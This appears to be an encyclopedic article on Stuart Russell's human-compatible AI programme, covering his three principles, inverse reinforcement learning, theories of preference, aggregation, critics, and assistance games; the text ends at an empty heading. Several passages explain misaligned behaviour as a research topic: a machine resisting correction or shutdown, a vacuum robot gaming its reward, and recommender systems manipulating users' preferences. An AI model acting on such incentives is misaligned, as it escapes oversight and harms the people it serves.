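# Human-Compatible AI: Value Alignment, Explainability and Cognitive Bias

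## What human-compatible AI is and where the idea came from

Human-compatible AI is a research programme that aims to build machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. It is one approach to value alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose goals match those of the people they affect. The programme's best-known statement is *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook.

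Human-compatible AI also involves cognitive bias and explainability. A machine that has to find out what people want must rely mostly on what they do and say, but people's choices contain systematic mistakes, which psychologists call cognitive biases. People also have to check what the machine has learned, and their biases affect the checking too. Explainability, roughly how well people can find out the reasons behind a system's output, is a common proposal for helping them check.

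### The standard model

Russell calls the ordinary way of building AI, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimises it, the standard model. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces the idea to Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and not about ends. In the seventeenth century, Antoine Arnauld added probability, so that the right action became the one with the best average outcome. Daniel Bernoulli then replaced money with utility, a measure of how much an outcome is worth to the person. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions can be described as maximising expected utility. Early AI researchers adopted this account of a rational person as their definition of an intelligent machine.

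In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error, the objective takes the form of a reward function. This is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is: one point, say, for each crumb a robot vacuum picks up. What the system learns is a policy, a rule that fixes what it does in each situation: if there is a crumb ahead, go forward; if there is a wall, turn. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total of rewards r over time,

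E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Russell and Peter Norvig use a vacuum robot in their textbook to show how a sensible-looking reward function goes wrong. If the robot earns its points for cleaning up dirt, the best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely.

The classic example of this mistake is the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then turned his food and his family to gold as well. In an interview for Conn's *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (2016), Russell said that what people ask for "is evidence for what we really want, but it's not ground truth". The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning in 1960, after watching a program learn to play checkers (draughts) far better than the man who wrote it. He wrote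 that if people cannot interfere effectively with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire.

Russell's favourite modern example is click-through. Social media companies choose what each user sees with algorithms that are typically set to maximise the probability that the user clicks. In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that an algorithm rewarded over the long run does better by changing users' tastes to make their clicks easier to predict than by catering to the tastes they already have. People with extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so on this account the algorithm nudges users towards the extremes.

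This is a sound argument that click-through is a bad objective in principle, since nothing in it penalises changing the user. How much damage click-through has done is an empirical question, and Russell's historical claims are much less secure. In the book, he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation, and his reference for the manipulation is a *Wired* article that he co-wrote.

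An objective can also fail because it leaves something out. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (Quanta Magazine, 2020), the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh describes getting stuck in San Francisco behind self-driving cars that had stopped in the street. The cars were avoiding contact with a moving object, as their programmers had told them to, but the object was something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind.

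Engineers can usually fix errors of this kind by switching the machine off and trying again. Russell worries that this will stop working as machines become more capable. Staying switched on and acquiring resources help with almost any objective, so a sufficiently capable machine with the wrong objective would have reason to resist correction. Russell thinks the underlying mistake is that AI borrowed its definition of intelligence from the one we use for people, which is how well they achieve their own objectives. That definition is reasonable for people, but because machines aren't entitled to objectives of their own as people are, Russell would judge them by how well they achieve ours. The standard model then becomes a special case, suited to chess or Go, where people can write down the whole objective.

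The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disputed the most alarming part of this argument in *The New York Times* in 2019, objecting that a machine could not be generally intelligent and still lack the common sense and values that would temper its behaviour. If Mitchell is right, the worst scenarios won't happen, but the stalled cars and click-maximising algorithms are still a problem because neither needs anything close to general intelligence.

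### The three principles

Russell proposes three principles to replace the standard model. They are guidance for researchers and developers, not laws for a machine to look up and obey.

Russell proposes the principle that "the machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." The word "only" rules out any value that the machine might place on its own existence. A robot may still protect itself because its owner would have to pay for repairs, but Russell argues that a built-in preference for self-preservation would add an incentive that is not strictly aligned with human well-being. The principle also rules out a single ideal set of values chosen by the designer. When asked "whose values are you going to put in?", Russell answers that nobody should put any in, and that the machine should learn to predict, separately for each person, which life that person would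 prefer. Animals count only as far as people care about them. Russell defends this by saying that it is hard to justify building machines that care more about animals than we do.

Russell's principle that "the machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are" excludes the single-minded optimiser. A machine that is certain of its objective has no reason to ask permission or to stop when people shout at it to stop, because the shouting gives it no information it needs. Russell expects an uncertain machine to accept correction because it can learn from a protest.

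Russell points out in *If We Succeed* that averaging over uncertainty about an objective is valid only when no further evidence about the objective can arrive. Suppose a household robot puts a probability of 0.6 on its owner wanting tea and 0.4 on coffee, and the right drink has a value of 1 and the wrong one 0. If the robot can learn nothing more, it should make tea, with an expected value of 0.6. A robot with a fixed objective that scored tea at 0.6 and coffee at 0.4 would do the same. But if the first robot can ask, and annoying the owner by asking subtracts 0.1, then asking has a value of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. No fixed scoring of the two drinks would lead a robot to ask. The practical difference between the two models is therefore that information about preferences flows from people to machines while the machines are running.

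Russell writes that "the ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." He means behaviour broadly, including commands, requests, inaction and the things people make. The principle excludes preferences that would never show up in any choice, actual or hypothetical; Russell thinks it is probably meaningless to say that such preferences exist. Machines that follow the principle learn from behaviour but need not imitate it. Russell's example is an official who takes bribes because his salary will not pay for his children's education. A machine that watched him should learn that he badly wants his children educated, and should look for ways to help him educate them without harming anyone else.

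Behaviour counts here as evidence, which a machine uses by updating a probability: it starts with an estimate and revises it when something happens that is likelier under one hypothesis than another. In one of Russell's examples a robot watches a traveller, Harriet, accept a window seat without checking whether an aisle seat is free. Russell gives no figures, but suppose the robot begins with a probability of 0.5 that she strongly prefers the aisle. Suppose also that someone with that preference would accept the window seat unchecked one time in ten, and anyone else six times in ten. Then the revised probability is

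(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14.

The result depends heavily on "one time in ten", an assumption about how reliably Harriet acts on what she wants. If she is tired or dislikes making a fuss, her behavior is much weaker evidence of what she wants than the robot's calculation implies.

### From insects to a research centre

The technical idea came before the worry about control. As Russell tells it, early in 1997 he was talking with two colleagues who studied how animals move: Michael Dickinson, who worked on fruit fly wings, and Bob Full, who ran cockroaches on a small treadmill. They thought of using reinforcement learning to train a simulated insect, but nobody knew what reward function to give it. Walking to the supermarket, Russell noticed how the slope and the broken paving changed his gait, and realised that they had the problem backwards. They already had the behaviour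 and needed a way to work out the reward function from it.

Russell (1998) presented this problem at a conference on computational learning theory in a three-page paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. It became known as inverse reinforcement learning. Russell later learned that economists had studied a similar problem under another name since the 1970s. One advantage of the approach, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is that a reward function transfers to new settings better than a policy does. A small change in the surroundings can make a copied policy useless even though the reward function behind it still applies.

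Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) presented the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They tried to recover a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, but met a difficulty that persists today, which is that a great many reward functions fit the same policy. A reward function that gives every outcome zero fits every policy, because it makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell therefore preferred reward functions under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. Computers can solve the resulting problem efficiently, but this preference is a rule of thumb, and the observed behaviour does not determine which candidate is correct.

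The other weak point was the word "optimal", which implies that the person being watched makes no errors, though in practice the method can tolerate some. Pieter Abbeel, a colleague of Russell's, used it to teach a computer to fly model helicopters through loops and spirals, and the computer flew better than the human experts. People react slowly and keep making and correcting small errors, but the algorithm recovered the path they were trying to fly. These errors scatter around the intended path. A bias that always pulls in the same direction would be harder to tell apart from a preference.

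By 2013 Russell was convinced that the long-term risk from AI was possibly the most important question facing humanity, and inverse reinforcement learning took on a new purpose. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, supported work on extending inverse reinforcement learning into a cooperative game between a person and a machine. The grant's stated aims already included studying how people's computational limits affect value alignment.

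In August 2016 Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Its stated focus was value alignment, and most of its money came from a $5,555,550 grant from the Open Philanthropy Project (Conn, 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*). The founding collaborators were mostly computer scientists, but they included Tom Griffiths, a professor of psychology and cognitive science. Human inconsistency was on the list of research topics from the start. Russell's January 2017 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, describe human beings as "nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, computationally limited, and heterogeneous" on a page headed "Reasons for working hard".

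Those slides also contain an earlier draft of the three principles, with "human values" where the book has "human preferences". Russell changed the word because readers took "values" to mean moral views, but he meant preferences about everything from pizza to the survival of the species.

In his 2022 essay, Russell restates the case for academic readers and is franker about what remains unsolved, including how to allow for human irrationality and for preferences that change over time. He also predicts that over the coming decade AI will probably move back from end-to-end deep learning towards modular systems built on logic and probability. That forecast looks poor so far, as large language models have come to dominate the field instead. Their developers do use human preferences, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people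 rate highly. RLHF therefore depends on fallible human judgement, and the systems it trains are quite unlike the ones Russell had in mind.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

Explainability here means the degree to which people can get correct and usable reasons for what a system does. The reasons must be both, since people may be given a fluent explanation that is false or a true one they can't use. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, and it mainly helps the developers who have to debug the model. The textbook chapter *Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence* describes the meanings of these words as overlapping, shifting and contested. It also warns that a system able to explain a wrong conclusion might do more harm than one that offers no explanation.

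"Bias" causes more confusion because three fields use it for different things. A cognitive bias is a systematic, predictable departure of human judgement from a standard of good reasoning. For example, a loan officer's estimate of an applicant's income may stay too close to the first figure mentioned. A system has an unfair bias when it systematically treats some groups of people worse than others, as when a lending program turns down reliable borrowers from one district more often than equally reliable borrowers from another. Statistical bias is the difference between an estimate's average over many samples and the true value, or E[θ̂] − θ, where θ̂ is the estimate and θ is the true value.

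Any of these kinds of bias can occur without the others. Suppose the lending program overstates the risk of default by two percentage points for half of its applicants and understates it by two points for the other half. Its average error is zero, but it still treats half the applicants unfairly, and this can happen without any error in human reasoning. One kind of bias can also cause another, as when a program learns from the past decisions of biased loan officers. Cognitive bias matters most for human-compatible AI because it affects both the evidence machines learn from and the people who check them.

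A related, older term is "friendly AI", which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced around 2001 for AI whose goals are reliably benevolent and stay so as the system improves itself. He later proposed aiming such a system at what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Russell shares the fear behind this work but starts from the preferences that individual people have now, and relies on the machine remaining uncertain about them.

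Human-centred AI is a broader movement than human-compatible AI, with roots in the study of how people use computers. *Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence* mentions the two together, and both are concerned with human control. Much of the work in human-centred AI, though, is on designing how the person and the system operate together, including whether a driver will still be paying attention when the car returns control. An excellent interface does not ensure that the system's objective is well chosen.

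Researchers who train agents to play games or drive cars sometimes also call those agents "human-compatible", meaning that they follow human conventions. For example, a self-driving car merges into traffic as other drivers expect, or a card-playing agent gives hints that its human partner can follow. The designers of such an agent may have fixed its objective completely in advance, as in the standard model.

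The human side of human-compatible AI, in Russell's sense of the term, remains difficult. A machine that assumes people are perfectly rational might well conclude that someone who lost a chess game wanted to lose. To avoid that error, it needs some account of how people go wrong. If that account is mistaken, someone has to notice, and whoever checks it has the same limitations as the player. So the question is how a machine can serve people whose behaviour is an unreliable guide to what they want, and who also make mistakes when they check the machine.

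## What counts as a human preference

If behaviour is an unreliable guide to what people want, "what people want" needs a precise definition. In his 2022 essay, Russell defines people's objectives as their "preferences among lotteries over complete futures".

### Lotteries over complete futures

A complete future is everything that happens from now on, in as much detail as anyone could care about. Getting a job is only part of a complete future, which also includes the whole life that follows and what happens to everyone else. A lottery is a set of complete futures, each with a probability. Nobody can pick a future directly, so every action amounts to picking a lottery. For example, taking the job might lead to one kind of life with a probability of 0.7 and to another with a probability of 0.3. To prefer one lottery to another is to rank it higher, all things considered.

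Lotteries can also measure how strongly someone wants something. Suppose Maya would most like to be a musician, then a teacher, then an office worker. That ranking doesn't show whether she likes teaching nearly as much as music or only slightly more than office work. To find out, we can offer her a choice between teaching for certain and a gamble that gives her music with probability p and office work otherwise. If we give music a utility of 1 and office work a utility of 0, and she finds the two options equally good when p is 0.8, then teaching has a utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

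Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem generalises this. If Maya's rankings meet four conditions, there is a utility function U such that she prefers lottery A to lottery B exactly when

Σ p_A(f) U(f) > Σ p_B(f) U(f),

where the sums run over all futures f, and p_A(f) is the probability that A gives to f. The conditions are that she can rank any two lotteries (completeness), that her rankings don't go round in circles (transitivity), that they don't jump when probabilities change slightly (continuity), and that mixing the same chance of some third outcome into both lotteries never reverses them (independence).

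Nobody has ever compared two complete futures, so most of what Russell calls preferences are rankings people would make if they could see the options and think them over. They differ from what economists call revealed preferences, which people show through their actual choices.

Completeness is the most doubtful of the conditions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to rank the two, which is different from finding them equally good. If she found them equally good, an extra hundred dollars on one side would decide the matter, and for many people it wouldn't. The paper also cites experiments in which people's preferences have such gaps.

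### Instructions, intentions, interests and values

"Doing what people want" can mean several other things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets, and each can call for a different response to the same request. Suppose Nadia tells her AI assistant, "Get me out of dinner with my mother tonight."

An assistant that followed Nadia's instruction literally might cancel the restaurant booking and tell nobody. One that followed her intention would send her mother a tactful excuse and suggest another day. Nadia has cancelled six of the last eight dinners, so an assistant guided by her revealed preferences might start declining invitations for her. Her informed preference is what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts. She doesn't know that her mother is going into hospital tomorrow, and if she did, she would want to go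 to the dinner. Her interests are what is good for her, whether or not she wants it. After a week of bad sleep, that may be an early night. Values, in Gabriel's sense, concern what the assistant morally ought to do. An assistant guided by them might refuse to invent an illness as an excuse, because Nadia's mother has a claim not to be lied to.

Russell's notion of preferences is closest to informed preferences. Gabriel sees a difficulty with this, because designers have to apply a "corrective lens" to get from observed preferences to informed ones, and they can't work out which lens to use from observation alone. He would rather align machines with moral principles because they can combine a user's directions with limits that protect other people, though somebody then has to choose the principles.

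*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values more narrowly, as criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely means to something else. By this definition, Nadia might value being someone her family can rely on. Her preference about tonight follows from that value and from what she believes about her mother's health, so a new fact can reverse the preference without changing the value.

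### Preference or mistake?

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. These defects need different treatment, and only some are mistakes.

A woman decides to give up smoking and then lights a cigarette. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layered, with momentary wants at one level and longer commitments at another. It also reviews the evidence for present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. In a simple model of this bias, people divide the value of a reward by one plus the delay in days. Suppose the cigarette is worth 4 when she smokes it, and the benefit of abstaining is worth 10 but arrives three days later. Ten days ahead, she values the cigarette at 4/11 ≈ 0.36 and abstaining at 10/14 ≈ 0.71, so she plans to abstain. When the moment comes,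 the values are 4 and 10/4 = 2.5, so she smokes, even though she has learned nothing new since making the plan.

The arithmetic can't show which of these is her real preference. The best reason for calling the cigarette a mistake is that she treats it as one herself. She makes plans against it, regrets it, and wants other motives to govern what she does. A contented smoker who knows the risks and has never tried to stop provides no such evidence. Anyone who calls his smoking a mistake is making a judgement about his health that he may not share.

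It is harder to decide how to treat the preferences of someone content with deprivation. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people with few opportunities and little hope reconcile themselves to hardship more easily than those raised in better circumstances. Their preferences have adapted to what was available. Sometimes they are mistaken, for example in believing that this is all they are entitled to, and information might correct the mistake. But a woman who knows what others have and still asks for nothing more may not be mistaken. To overrule her, an outsider would need a standard of well-being independent of her preferences. Gabriel thinks people agree fairly widely on the core of such a standard, which includes health, security and education. Russell is less able to use one because he doesn't want designers to install their own ideals. A machine could still give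 her more options without choosing among them, and Russell expects machines that are uncertain about people's preferences to do this.

A sadist may be well informed, consistent and sincere. As Gabriel points out, following Hume, full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any aim, including hurting people. Correcting errors won't remove the sadist's preference, because it isn't a mistake. The objection to satisfying it is that other people would be hurt, and this holds even if it is what he really wants.

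It is sometimes clearly right to look behind people's choices. A man who drinks cleaning fluid because he thinks it is water does not prefer cleaning fluid. Many welfare economists have gone much further. After experiments showed how inconsistent people's choices are, they treated the inconsistencies as errors and tried to reconstruct what each person would choose with full information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control. They took these hypothetical choices to show the person's true preferences.

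In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this approach for treating a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. On this view, removing the person's errors would leave a complete and consistent set of preferences. Psychology gives no reason to think that such an inner agent exists.

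A classic experiment that Kanwal and Tran cite shows why this matters. People view a medical treatment more favourably when doctors describe its results as survival rates rather than death rates. Suppose a patient accepts an operation that 90 per cent of patients survive and refuses one that kills 10 per cent. To be consistent, she must give up one of these answers, but that doesn't settle which one. More information won't help because she already has the numbers, and she may have no true preference beneath the two answers.

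This criticism is an objection to any machine that would reconstruct a person's whole set of preferences and then act on the result. It doesn't apply to the cleaning fluid case, where there is a specific false belief to correct. Observing behaviour doesn't solve the problem either, since there is a proof that behaviour alone can't separate what a person wants from the errors the person makes.

### Preferences that change

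The idea of an inner rational agent is even less useful when a machine has changed the person's tastes. Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, each of a person's possible cognitive states θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the machine's actions can move the person from one state to another.

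Their example is Bob, who doesn't want a recommendation system to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more of them. By his original preferences the first recommendation is worth −100. By his new ones each later recommendation is worth +100. Suppose the system judges each moment by the preferences Bob has at that moment. It then maximises

Σ R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1),

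where s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is what the system does, and θt is Bob's state of mind at the time. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Whenever the system plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

The seemingly safer rule of judging everything by Bob's initial preferences will make the system work to keep him a conspiracy theorist if he is one when it measures them. The rule also doesn't reliably stop a machine from changing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek most wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A machine that goes by his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there while he is miserable.

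Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation counts, and find a flaw in each.

| Preferences that judge the outcome | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It pays to convert Bob |
| Those the person ends up with | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation pays even sooner |
| Those the person starts with | Bob can get stuck, and Derek becomes a miserable poet |
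| Those the person would have had without the machine | The machine can't help anyone's preferences improve, and Derek's problem remains |
| Those at each moment, with a ban on altering their natural course | The machine often has to do nothing |
| Those of the present moment, with no regard for later ones | Clickbait still pays, and the machine can't plan |
| One set that the designers single out as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it may still change the person |
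| All the sets the person could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as high as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

The mathematics provides no way to distinguish teaching from indoctrination. The numbers in the conspiracy-theory example could be exactly the same for a reluctant child who takes piano lessons and comes to love playing, which many people would approve of. Russell argues in his essay that newborn babies lack the rich preferences of adults, so a rule against all influence on preferences would forbid raising children. He still worries about machines that mould people's tastes, as in his click-through example, and compares their influence to propaganda. He asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two, and leaves the question open.

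This is a serious difficulty for Russell's approach because even all the evidence, including exactly what Bob wanted before and after the recommendations, would not settle which of his preferences the machine should serve. Alice, another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, raises the same problem. She tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order some. Her position is much like the smoker's, except that she may simply have changed her mind.

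Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer to what is best for someone whose preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of how to do it. This is only partly reassuring, since a friend who helps someone isn't running a policy optimised over millions of users. Optimisation turns a small reward for influencing people into a systematic push to do so.

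### When people disagree

A machine that serves many people has to weigh their preferences against one another. The standard argument for adding them up is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Assume that each person's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that the machine's do too, and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Assume also that whenever everybody prefers one outcome to another, the machine does as well. Then the machine's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

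U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

The theorem doesn't specify the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, since someone who didn't know which of these people they would be should assume an equal chance of being each one.

But equal weights mean little without a common scale. Suppose Ana wants a park on an empty site and Ben wants a car park, and each gives 1 to the option they want and 0 to the other. The totals are equal. If Ben's preferences are written on a scale from 0 to 2 instead, the car park wins. Yet his preferences haven't changed, because the theorem fixes a person's utilities only up to the choice of zero point and unit. To fix the scale, someone has to compare how much the site matters to Ana and to Ben. People do make such comparisons, and few would treat a slight inconvenience to one person as equal to a severe illness for another. Zhi-Xuan and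 colleagues argue that each comparison needs a moral justification, and that utility theory doesn't supply one.

Sadists are a problem for aggregating preferences too. If a thousand spectators each gain 1 unit of utility from watching a man be humiliated, and he loses 500, the total favours humiliating him. Russell lists the preferences of evil individuals among the unsolved problems of aggregation, along with comparing gains and losses between people and the desire to be better off than one's neighbours.

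Developers already aggregate preferences, often without presenting this as a moral decision. In RLHF, they usually pool many people's ratings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a recent proof that this is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every alternative they rank below it. This rule doesn't account for how strongly people feel, so a rater who finds an answer slightly clumsy has as much influence as one it demeans. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, the model will learn to use it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people the harm would affect, partly because they tend to know more about it.

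### Are preferences the wrong target?

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that researchers have hardly asked what counts as a human preference. They read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Their sample came from papers that cite four well-known works on training from human feedback, so it probably overstates how much the wider field relies on preferences.

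The objection to this practice has several parts, which different critics emphasise. Put together, they make the following argument:

1. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, which are what they care about more deeply.
2. Some values have no common measure, so no utility function can represent them all.
3. Facts about what people choose don't settle what anyone ought to do.
4. People want conflicting things, so someone has to decide whose wants count.
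5. Some preferences do harm even when they are coherent and well informed.
6. Preferences are therefore at most evidence about what machines should aim at.

In discussing the claim that preferences are constructed, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a bare ranking leaves out the reasons behind it, so a machine that has learned the ranking may extend it to new cases in ways the person would reject. Russell's definition accounts for part of this objection, because a ranking of complete futures reflects whatever reasons a person has, including concern for fairness or for keeping promises. The objection is still a good argument that machines should learn people's reasons as well as their choices, which Russell could accept without changing the target.

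The claim that some values have no common measure is a stronger objection to completeness, the requirement that people can rank any two options. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, takes the claim from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that liberty, equality and mercy can conflict with no scale on which to weigh them. The usual defence of completeness is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can be led into a loss. For example, an agent that can't rank a holiday against a bicycle might swap a holiday with free breakfast for the bicycle, and then swap the bicycle for the same holiday without breakfast, which leaves it worse off than when it started. But the agent can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. Gaps in preferences therefore needn't be irrational, and a definition that requires people to rank everything describes them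 wrongly.

Russell could give up completeness and have the machine leave the choice to the person wherever their preferences have a gap. Spizzirri replies that a machine that acts must still pick something. It can weigh the values anyway, choose arbitrarily or ask a human every time, but asking doesn't scale. This is a fair worry for a machine that makes thousands of decisions an hour, but much less so for one that helps somebody decide whether to emigrate.

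Spizzirri also relies on Hume's point that no set of facts entails a conclusion about what ought to be done. Someone who picks one answer over another may be expressing a deep conviction, a passing whim or a misunderstanding, and the record of the choice looks the same in each case. This is true, but Russell doesn't try to derive an "ought" from behaviour. He starts from the moral premise that machines should serve human preferences and uses behaviour to find out what those preferences are. Spizzirri objects that assuming people's values take the form of a utility function is already a moral commitment. It is, but his own proposal, that machines should develop values through continuing interaction with people, also needs a moral starting point.

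Spizzirri's more distinctive claim is that any fixed statement of values will go out of date, because machines change the world it was written for. For example, designers might require an assistant to get the user's consent, and take consent to mean explicit approval. After years of use, people may approve almost anything because the assistant has cultivated their trust. Spizzirri sees the danger in closure, the point at which the process a specification governs stops revising it. Russell's machines keep revising their estimates while they run, which answers part of the objection. But revision doesn't help if the machine has influenced the approval it is learning from, as it did with Bob.

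In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) approaches the question of whose wants count by treating alignment as a matter of governance. He draws on the economics of delegation, in which one party acts on behalf of another. He argues that problems can arise in a system's objective, in the information people have about it, or in whose interests it serves, and that fixing one of these may not fix the others. A predictive policing system could meet its objective and be fully transparent to the police while still failing the neighbourhoods it sends them to. LaCroix concludes that institutions have to keep negotiating whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost".

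Russell agrees that institutions matter. He writes that AI needs a theory of how systems fit into society and that, without one, the market will decide how they fit, probably badly. But he gives institutions the job of getting people to adopt a sound design, whereas LaCroix thinks they also have to decide what counts as sound. LaCroix seems to be right, since no design can supply Harsanyi's weights by itself.

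Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that preferences can do harm, because people say they want accuracy and honesty but reward flattery in the moment, and because even coherent, widely shared preferences have driven societies into corruption and collapse. They would train AI for competence within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and leave room for differing values only inside those limits. Their assistant would write a persuasive sales pitch but wouldn't make up a customer's testimonial. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view from statistics in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*. They argue that people are reasonably good at stating rational principles but bad at acting on them, so designers should start from the principles.

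What people say they want differs from what they reward, and this is a reason to look for informed preferences rather than to abandon preferences. Kazeev and Phan nearly concede this when they describe their limits as what people aspire to on reflection. But their historical claim would justify overriding even considered preferences. It also requires someone to judge which values have made societies fail, the kind of judgement Russell wants to prevent by refusing to let designers put in their own values.

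The critics disagree about what should replace preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want machines to follow standards suited to their roles and negotiated by the people affected. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would meet the ideal of a good assistant. Kazeev and Phan object that people with bad values could negotiate bad standards. Full negotiation would also be slow, so *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that machines use cheaper approximations of what people would agree to. It treats mutual benefit as the aim of agreement and defines benefit by people's preferences or welfare. A machine that tries to predict an agreement therefore still has to find out what each party wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' good assistant also has to find out what people want, and the first quality they ask of it is that it not presume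 to be certain it knows.

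## Assistance games: helping while learning the goal

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine work towards the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. It turns Russell's three principles into a problem that a computer can try to solve. A Berkeley group that included Russell introduced the model in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Another group had published a similar model in 2014.

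### The parts of the game

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the game by these parts:

- a set of states S, each of which describes the whole situation, such as everything on a kitchen counter
- a set of actions for the person, Aᴴ, and another for the machine, Aᴿ
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and what both players do
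- a set Θ of reward parameters θ, each of which stands for one goal the person might have
- a prior p(s₁, θ), which gives the probability of each starting state and goal before anyone acts
- a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which the players share
- a discount factor γ, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

At the start, chance picks a goal from the prior and only the person sees it. The person's policy π_H can therefore depend on θ. The machine's policy π_R can depend only on the history of states and actions so far. Both players try to maximise the same quantity, their expected return:

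J(π_H, π_R) = E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)].

The expectation averages over all the goals in the prior, so a machine scores well only if it can help people who want different things. Solving the game means finding the pair of policies with the highest J. Since designers can't choose how people behave, they usually assume a model of the person's behavior and look for the machine's best response to it.

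Somebody still has to supply Θ and the prior. If a person wants something that isn't in Θ, the machine gives it a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise that.

### Asking, waiting and accepting correction

Suppose Lena is equally likely to be making bread or pancakes, and her kitchen robot sees her take down the strong flour. She would do this with a probability of 0.9 if she were making bread and 0.2 if she were making pancakes. The probability that she is making bread rises to

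(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82.

Helping with the right recipe has a value of 10, helping with the wrong one has a value of −10, and asking has a value of −1 because it interrupts Lena. If the robot starts on the bread now, the expected value is 0.82 × 10 − 0.18 × 10 ≈ 6.4. If it asks first and Lena answers correctly, it will help with the right recipe, for a total value of 10 − 1 = 9, so it should ask.

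More generally, if the likelier recipe has probability p, acting on it is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. This exceeds 9 only when p > 0.95. Suppose that before the robot can speak, Lena also warms a jug of water, which again has probability 0.9 if she is making bread and 0.2 if she is making pancakes. The probability of bread is now 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.04) ≈ 0.953, which is just high enough for the robot to start on the bread without asking.

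The robot could also wait and watch. If there is no penalty for watching, it should keep watching, because it can only learn more. But if each further observation of Lena's cooking carries the same penalty as a question, asking is better, because only her answer settles the matter.

The robot learns from correction in the same way. Suppose it starts on the bread and Lena takes the bowl away. If she would do this 95% of the time when the robot is wrong and 5% of the time when it is right, the probability that bread is the goal falls from 0.953 to about 0.52, and the robot should stop and ask. Whether an uncertain machine will also let people switch it off depends on further conditions.

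These conclusions depend on how accurate the model of Lena is. If she uses strong flour for everything, the robot has learned nothing from watching her take it down. If she gives the wrong answer one time in twenty, a question is worth only 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 − 1 = 8, and the robot should act without asking whenever p is above 0.9. The less reliable a machine expects people's answers to be, the less reason it has to consult them.

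### Why watching is not enough

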